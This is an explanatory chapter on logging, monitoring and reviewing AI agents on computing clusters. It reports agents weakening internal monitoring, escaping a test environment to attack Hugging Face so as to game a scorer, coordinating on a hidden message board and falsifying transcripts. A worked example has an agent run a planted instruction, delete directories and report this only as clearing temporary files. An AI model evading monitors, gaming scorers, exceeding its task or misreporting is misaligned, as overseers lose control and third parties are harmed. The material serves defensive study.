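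When a node's log collector stops, the log server receives nothing, just as it would if the node were idle. To distinguish the two, each node can send a numbered message every minute, and the server can alert someone when one doesn't arrive. This check would miss a collector that still runs after somebody has removed half its rules, so the server should also store the collector's configuration and report changes to it. An agent that works on monitoring software shouldn't be able to install its own changes. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its agents had weakened parts of its internal monitoring during coding tasks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

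### Logs as a risk to the people in them

Copying logs to more places protects the evidence in them but also increases the risk of leaking secrets. Transcripts may contain passwords and unpublished results, and storage logs can reveal when Ana's colleagues work and what they name their files, even if they have never used an agent. A server that collects all this from an entire cluster would be a very attractive target for an intruder.

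The collector should remove secrets before it hashes and forwards an entry, because removing them later breaks the hash chain. A filter can detect access keys with a known format, but it will probably miss a password in an ordinary sentence, and it can't detect an unpublished result. If a key gets into the log, Ana should cancel it and get a new one, since she can't be sure that every copy of the entry is gone.

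A centre can also build the chain so that it still passes the check after text is deleted. Agent Flight Recorder does this by keeping each event's text in separate storage, encrypted when the privacy option is on. The chain contains only a few details of the event, such as the time and the name of the tool, and a hash of the text. However, hashing alone doesn't hide short, predictable text. Someone who suspects that an entry contains a particular command could hash that command and compare the two hashes, unless the recorder adds a random value to each text before hashing it.

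Reviewers rarely need the whole log. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, each entry has a type, and the trusted server gives a reviewer keys only for permitted types. The reviewer can read those entries but can't alter them undetected. Agent Flight Recorder uses a separate key for each event, so someone investigating three events out of a thousand gets three keys. It derives the keys in a batch from one batch key, so anyone who obtains that key can read the whole batch. To investigate the deletion at 13:07, Ana's centre could release her agent's entries from that session and withhold project B's text unless the reviewer needed it to decide the case. Someone other than the reviewer should approve the access request, and the centre should log what the reviewer opens.

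How long to keep the logs depends on what they contain. Two weeks is a reasonable starting point for full system call records and prompts. A centre can keep the hashes much longer, because they reveal almost nothing and, at one 32-byte hash a minute, take up only about 17 megabytes a year. After deleting the text, the centre can still use the hash to check whether a copy that Ana saved is genuine, but it can't recover the text from the hash.

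The centre can delete encrypted text by destroying its key, but in Agent Flight Recorder it also has to destroy or replace the batch key, because anyone with the batch key can recreate the key for a single event. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this satisfies the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. They expect compliance to depend on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining details still identify a person.

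The law may also require logs. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to "allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. According to Zhao, this duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by Annex I. Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use or the product it belongs to, so running on a research cluster doesn't make Ana's agent high-risk. Article 12 doesn't prescribe hash chains or a blockchain.

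A draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force requires tamper-evident audit records from software that implements it, but creates no legal duty. Its minimum fields include the requested action but not the details that determine its effect. A log with only these fields might show that Ana's agent asked to delete something, but not which directory.

A centre should tell users how it handles logs before they log in. RCAC tells its users that it routinely logs, archives and analyses their activity, including the applications they run and the contents of their batch scripts. It gives performance, resource use and optimization as the reasons, but doesn't set a retention period in the notice. A centre that starts collecting agents' prompts, or using its logs to investigate people, should say so in its notice, along with who can read the logs and when it deletes them. The notice should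 go to everyone on the cluster, because project B's members can appear in the transcript of an agent that Ana started.

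## Monitoring infrastructure and reconstructing what an agent did

A protected log helps only if someone reads it. Monitoring means reading the records while an agent is still working, so that staff notice trouble early. Response means stopping or limiting the agent once something looks wrong. Review afterwards establishes what happened and, as far as possible, why.

Review needs a higher standard of proof than monitoring. A monitor can act on suspicion because, if it wrongly suspects Ana's agent, she only loses some time while somebody checks. If a reviewer wrongly concludes that the agent leaked project B's results, she could lose her account, so the reviewer needs evidence that would convince someone who doubts the conclusion. Even when an alarm is correct, staff may decide not to act, as happened at OpenAI in June 2026, or act so fast that they destroy evidence.

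### AEGIS and its task profiles

AEGIS, the monitor from *Attestation is All You Need*, starts from a written profile of what a task needs and treats everything else as a violation. The profile can limit the paths an agent may use, the addresses it contacts, the amount of data it sends, the programs it starts and how long it runs. It can also forbid exchanges with other agents. A user can write the profile by hand, adapt a template, or have a language model derive it from the task description. AEGIS then works as follows:

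1. It signs the profile and ties it to the agent's Slurm job number, so that nobody can substitute a looser one.
2. On each compute node, eBPF probes record when the agent opens, reads or writes a file, makes a connection, sends data or starts a program.
3. Once a second, the node sends a signed summary of these events to a central verifier.
4. The verifier compares the summary with the profile. It also compares agents with each other, and raises an alert if one reads a path that another wrote to shortly before.
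5. Depending on how serious the violation is, AEGIS slows the job, removes its access to shared storage, suspends it, or terminates it and revokes its credentials. It sends these orders through Slurm.

AEGIS could monitor Ana's agent only if she ran it inside a Slurm job, because AEGIS has no probes on the login nodes. If her profile allowed only project A, AEGIS would flag an attempt to open project B's results as a violation within about a second, even though the kernel permits it. The deletion of `tmp_run` would be harder to detect, because none of the six system calls that AEGIS records removes a file. The verifier would receive a record that `rm` had started and which directories it opened. It would flag a violation only if the profile banned `rm`, and a Python script that removed the same directory would still pass.

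The developers tested AEGIS on four attacks they had built themselves: a poisoned file on shared storage, planted text in a shared temporary directory, a compromised tool, and two agents that cooperate to move data out. On a real compute node, AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, after a median of half a second. The developers started each attack midway through the one-second reporting interval, so this delay mostly reflects the reporting schedule.

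In the half second before AEGIS detected them, the hijacked agents sent a median of 68, 50, 519 and 503 bytes in the four attacks. The complete payloads in a simulated version of the same attacks were 68, 50, 519 and 521 bytes, so AEGIS seems to have raised the alarm after nearly all the data had been sent. Its developers acknowledge that it contains a violation but doesn't prevent the first step. Containment is very useful for a dataset of several terabytes, but an access key fits into 68 bytes and could be sent in full before detection.

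In the simulated tests, AEGIS detected three of the four attacks (75%) using its constraints and its comparison between agents. When the developers added attack signatures, a list of known injection patterns, it also detected the fourth, the compromised tool. The signatures are off by default.

These percentages count attacks out of four. Suppose the four had been a random sample of real attacks. A monitor that detects only 47% of attacks would still catch four out of four about one time in twenty, since

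0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05.

The developers of AEGIS wrote both the attacks and the defence, so the sample wasn't random either. When they switched off any one of four detection mechanisms, AEGIS missed only the attack that mechanism was meant to catch. A profile that contained only file paths, which is probably what Ana would write first, caught none of the four attacks. For comparison, the developers tested a data-loss-prevention system, file auditing and a strict sandbox on the same four attacks, and each caught two.

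AEGIS raised no alerts on six harmless workflows totaling 42 actions. This is encouraging but weak evidence of how it would perform across a whole cluster, because six sessions without an alert would be unsurprising even if the monitor wrongly flagged a third of all sessions.

Running it adds little overhead. The verifier used about 0.04% of the processor's time on the test node. In a stress test that did nothing but open or read files, the probes slowed opening by 24% and reading by 28%. In the developers' simulations of ordinary work, the overhead was 0.3% for jobs that mostly calculate and 3.9% for jobs that mostly read and write. The prototype has one central verifier, which the developers don't yet consider suitable for systems with thousands of nodes.

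### A runtime for MPI and batch jobs

*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (Metere, 2026) describes a runtime that controls which jobs an agent can start and whether they may keep running. It is for batch jobs and programs that use MPI, a standard that lets many processes, called ranks, work together on one calculation across several nodes.

Whenever the agent tries to launch a job, a gate checks the program, number of ranks, time limit and remaining budget against the site's policy. It rejects any command it can't fully parse. The gate doesn't use a language model, so an auditor can later recompute its decision from the policy and the command. Once the job starts, a small supervisor process runs beside each rank. The rank may continue only while it holds a lease, a permission that expires after a few seconds unless a group of coordinator processes votes to renew it. The supervisor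 pauses the rank if the lease expires, and kills it if the node's hardware security key reports tampering.

Metere tested the gate with 16 agents running a small open model. Each had to run a physics simulation and report the average pressure. Two of them found planted orders in the site notes, and two more had the orders in their prompts. Over five runs, these four agents tried 24 times to launch a planted job. The gate blocked all 24 attempts and allowed all 108 legitimate launches.

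The planted orders were an easy test of the gate. They called for a 64-rank job and a Slurm job that would archive the home directory, while the policy allowed only one program, on one rank, without Slurm. The gate would have allowed an order to run the permitted program with false input. All the tests ran on a single computer. Metere works for the company that develops the runtime and its hardware key.

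The agents' reports contained errors that the gate was not designed to catch. In the most successful run, ten of the 16 agents reported a pressure, and only five of those figures were within 1% of the value in the agent's own simulation log. In an earlier run with vaguer instructions, 12 agents ran the simulation with its default settings instead of their assigned temperature. These errors broke no rule, and Metere found them only by recomputing the results from the logs.

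| | AEGIS | Metere's runtime |
|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Files, connections, data volumes and programs, once a second | Each launch, then each rank's permission to continue |
| What it can do | Slow, cut off, suspend or terminate a job | Refuse a launch, pause or kill a rank |
| Who installs it | Administrators, on every node | The user; an administrator makes the hardware key accessible once |
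| Tests of harmless use | 42 actions, no alerts | 108 launches, no refusals |
| An attempt to read project B | A violation, if the profile excludes B | Not checked by the launch gate |
| The deletion of `tmp_run` | A violation only if the profile bans the program used | Not checked by the launch gate |

AEGIS fits Ana's errand better, because her risks come from what the agent reads and deletes. Metere's runtime suits agents that submit large jobs, and a researcher can start using it without waiting for the centre to change its kernel or scheduler.

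### Why most alerts are false

Suppose agents on a cluster run 5,000 sessions in a month, and five of them do harm. The centre's monitor detects 99% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It then produces

5 × 0.99 = 4.95 true alerts and 4,995 × 0.01 = 49.95 false ones.

The share of true alerts is

4.95 / (4.95 + 49.95) ≈ 0.09,

or about one in eleven. The monitor is accurate by any ordinary standard, but harmless sessions outnumber harmful ones by a thousand to one, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the alerts.

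A higher detection rate would hardly make the alerts more reliable. Even if a monitor caught all five harmful sessions, only one alert in eleven would be true. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would make about half the alerts true. A developer who reports only a detection rate therefore leaves out the false alarm rate, which matters most to the people who answer the alerts.

Checking 55 alerts a month at half an hour each takes about 27 hours, which one person can manage. If one in three sessions raised a false alarm, the same centre would need five people working full-time to check them. Six test sessions without a false alarm can't rule out a rate that high. It also matters whether the rate is measured per session or per command. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of commands would raise 17 false alarms in an eight-hour session of 1,700 commands.

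Combining two signals can greatly reduce the share of alerts that are false. If two monitors, each with the rates above, made mistakes independently, and staff checked only sessions that both had flagged, nine out of ten alerts would be true. But real signals are rarely independent. When a researcher moves a large dataset for a legitimate reason, the monitors for data volume and network connections may both flag the session.

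The false alarm rate should also determine how severe an automatic response can be. Terminating every flagged session would stop about ten harmless ones for each harmful one. Suspending a job is usually a better first step, since staff can undo it and the program's memory stays available as evidence. In one of Metere's tests, all 16 ranks of an MPI job stopped when half the coordinators failed, resumed when they came back seconds later, and finished normally. A job that waits overnight for staff to review it may not recover as well, because its connections can time out.

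### A review of Ana's missing directory

The details below are invented, but a review of most incidents on a cluster could follow the same seven steps. Ana comes back from lunch at 14:10 and finds that `tmp_run` is gone. The agent has finished its report and is waiting for her reply. A second agent is making plots for project B under the same account.

1. **Preserve the evidence.** Ana doesn't ask the agent to explain or repair anything, because a new message could lead it to run more commands. She pauses the harness and copies the transcript to a place the agent can't write to, along with the harness's settings and the failed job's log. She then sends a hash of each copy to the security office. The centre sets aside the system records for her account before they expire, and checks whether any snapshot still contains the checkpoints.
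2. **Fix the time window.** According to the storage log, a colleague added a file to `tmp_run` at 11:52, so somebody removed it between then and 14:10. The reviewer extends the window back to the start of each agent's session, since the cause may lie there, and forward to the present, since a background process or a queued job may still be running.
3. **Identify the sessions.** Three things were active under Ana's user ID: her own shell and the two agents. The reviewer lists all of them, with their process numbers and any jobs or subagents they started, and doesn't yet assume that the agent in project A was responsible.
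4. **Build a timeline from independent logs.** The reviewer starts with records that the agent couldn't change, from storage, the kernel, Slurm and the network. Before relying on a gap in any of them, the reviewer checks whether the log lost entries and whether the clocks agree.
5. **Compare the timeline with the transcript and the task.** Each system event should have a matching tool call, and each tool call should have had the effect it reports. The reviewer then compares the actions with Ana's request.
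6. **Find the affected files and people.** The search covers everything the responsible process changed, and isn't limited to what somebody has missed.
7. **State what remains unknown.** The report separates findings from inferences and names the records that could have answered the open questions.

In the finished timeline, the transcript's entries stand beside those from the system.

| Time | Record | Event |
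|---|---|---|
| 03:42 | Slurm | Job 48213 fails |
| 12:58 | Process log | Ana starts the harness in project A |
| 13:05 | Transcript | The agent reads the job's log, which ends with "disk full, run free_space.sh" |
| 13:07:11 | Transcript | The agent runs `bash free_space.sh` without having opened the script |
| 13:07:12 | Storage log | `tmp_mesh` disappears |
| 13:07:18 | Storage log | `tmp_run` disappears |
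| 13:09 | Transcript | The agent reports that the disk was full and that it "cleared temporary files" |

Process records trace both deletions to the script, and the script to the harness in project A, so the second agent was not responsible. The sixth step shows that the script deleted `tmp_mesh` as well as `tmp_run`. Nobody had reported the loss of `tmp_mesh`, which belongs to a colleague who is away until Monday.

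The line in the log looks like a planted instruction. The reviewer searches project A's code for it and finds it in a wrapper script, where a colleague wrote it two years ago, when the project's `tmp_` directories still held only temporary files. Ana never got a permission prompt because in the spring she had added a rule to her settings that allows any `bash` command.

| Question | Answer | Basis |
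|---|---|---|
| Did the agent's session delete the directories? | Yes | Storage log, process log and transcript agree |
| Had Ana asked for this? | No, she asked only for an explanation | Her messages in the transcript |
| Who approved the command? | Nobody at the time; her standing rule allowed it | Harness settings and transcript |
| Did the line in the log cause the deletion? | Probably | It reached the model two minutes earlier; a rerun without it could test this |
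| Did someone plant the line to attack the project? | No sign of it | The project's version history |
| Did the agent read project B's files? | Unknown | The transcript contains no such read, but no independent log covers reads |

The centre doesn't need to settle the fourth question to correct the wrapper script, ask Ana to remove her rule, and tell both projects what it knows. The last row belongs in the review even if nobody has complained. Project B's members may have to decide whether to treat their results as disclosed, and a reviewer who left the row out would be making that decision for them.

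### Hugging Face's reconstruction

Real incidents can be much larger than Ana's. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on a benchmark of hacking tasks when some of the agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a group of outside researchers then examined the incident using different records.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's own monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security signals, detected the intrusion through a correlation between several of them. OpenAI later dated the start of the main break-in to 11 July, and Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, so detection took at most five days.

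The company then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to work out the sequence, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. It estimates that the analysis took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. A computing centre that plans to use a model in its reviews should test a local one beforehand on the kind of log it expects to examine.

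According to a later, fuller technical account, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the agent took about 17,600 actions, grouped into some 6,280 clusters, between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Hugging Face reconstructed these actions from the agent's own logs, which it recovered from a code sandbox the agent had used. This was fortunate, since another intruder might leave no such logs. Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026), so the total is a poor measure of the harm.

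These logs showed what the agents had done, but Hugging Face had to infer why. It concluded that they wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' transcripts, including their reasoning. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Recorded reasoning is imperfect evidence of a motive, but here it came from many agents and was consistent with their other efforts to deceive the scorer.

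Hugging Face also couldn't tell from its logs whose agents they were, and on 16 July it didn't yet know which model was behind them. It found out by chance four days later. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials OpenAI had found in its own investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

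### What OpenAI noticed, and when

OpenAI had several earlier chances to recognize the problem. According to its technical report, agents began in May to leave each other messages in a package service that they were only supposed to download software from. Around 26 May, an internal team observed some of this messaging and some forbidden internet access. The table lists the later signals and also draws on Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

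| Date | Signal | OpenAI's reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert about network scanning inside the research environment | Staff traced it to a hacking evaluation and advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert after the package service had failed | Staff found a break-in at administrator level, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
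| 16 July | Hugging Face's public disclosure | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual identity-related calls | Staff investigated |
| 20 July | Hugging Face's answer about the credentials | OpenAI recognized its own agents as the likely source and began containment |

The activity that led to the intrusion began on 8 July, and OpenAI identified it 12 days later. It took 55 days from the observation in May to connect the agents' messaging with an attack on another company.

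The 27 June alert was a true positive, and the responders traced it to the right evaluation. They may have readily accepted the scanning because the agents' task was to hack something. Staff on a cluster could similarly dismiss a burst of file searches because agents are known to search a lot. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. In early July, the leaders responsible for detection didn't know that the agents had a message board or why it mattered. One team had seen the messages, but others had handled the alerts.

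OpenAI had also given many workloads the same credential for the package service, so a record that identifies only the credential can't show which agent used it. Staff did set one good example in their response on 5 July by preserving the damaged service's storage when they took the service offline, so later investigators could still examine it.

### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI on the outside investigation. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

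*The agents used better integrity primitives*, a forum post about the investigation, reports that the transcripts, unlike every system log, had no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the times in the time available. METR estimated them with its own method, which it checked against 20 known times. A centre can avoid this problem with little effort by requiring harnesses to record a time with every tool call.

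Some of the transcripts were also wrong. The agents incorrectly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. In about 7% of the transcripts, METR found recorded commands that differed from the ones that had run. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026), describes these mismatches as small tests that were easy to notice. The agents also tried to alter past entries, but the investigators saw no successful change to the stored transcripts. A hash chain wouldn't reveal the falsified commands, but a process log would, so the fifth step of Ana's review checks each call against that log.

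Three people couldn't read 1,300 very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which METR calls often unreliable. Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a forum version of the report, point to a footnote about an agent that submitted malicious code under a harmless description. The AI analyst failed to say clearly that this was deceptive, and a second AI analyst then suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too serious. METR mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack on a small scale. A reviewer who needs a model's help should use one unrelated to the agent under review and personally read the passages behind every important finding.

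METR estimates that it used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free of charge. That is about $300 per transcript, though some of the credits went to experiments. The investigators couldn't test possible causes by changing one thing and rerunning the model responsible for most of the activity, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. A centre that wants to be able to run such tests in its own reviews should record the exact model version and settings of each session, although only the provider can keep the model available.

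OpenAI defined the period the investigation covered, which left out the first weeks of messaging and the later compromise of its own systems, and it could remove non-public information from the report. Some commenters conclude that nobody should call the result independent. METR took no payment and stands by its findings, but admits that it weighed the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR now wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. The same conflict could arise on a cluster. If Ana blames the missing snapshots on the computing centre, the centre's staff should supply the logs, but someone else should decide which questions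 the review covers.

### Incidents that surface months later

Anthropic's models caused similar incidents, some of which took longer to come to light. On 30 July 2026, the company disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). The earliest incident happened in April, at least three months before the disclosure.

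Records from outside the agent's environment can shorten that delay because they don't depend on anyone suspecting the agent. For example, firewall alerts reportedly exposed unauthorized actions during the training of an agent called ROME.

If a centre kept all its detailed records for only two weeks, it would have very little left to review after three months. It could keep a list of the programs that agents started for much longer, because the list is small. Six months of the list would take up about 440 gigabytes, at the earlier estimate of 2.4 gigabytes a day for a cluster with as many agent users as Harvard's. A reviewer in July could still use the list and the storage servers' record of deletions to establish which agent had removed a directory in April, though the text the model had read beforehand would be gone.
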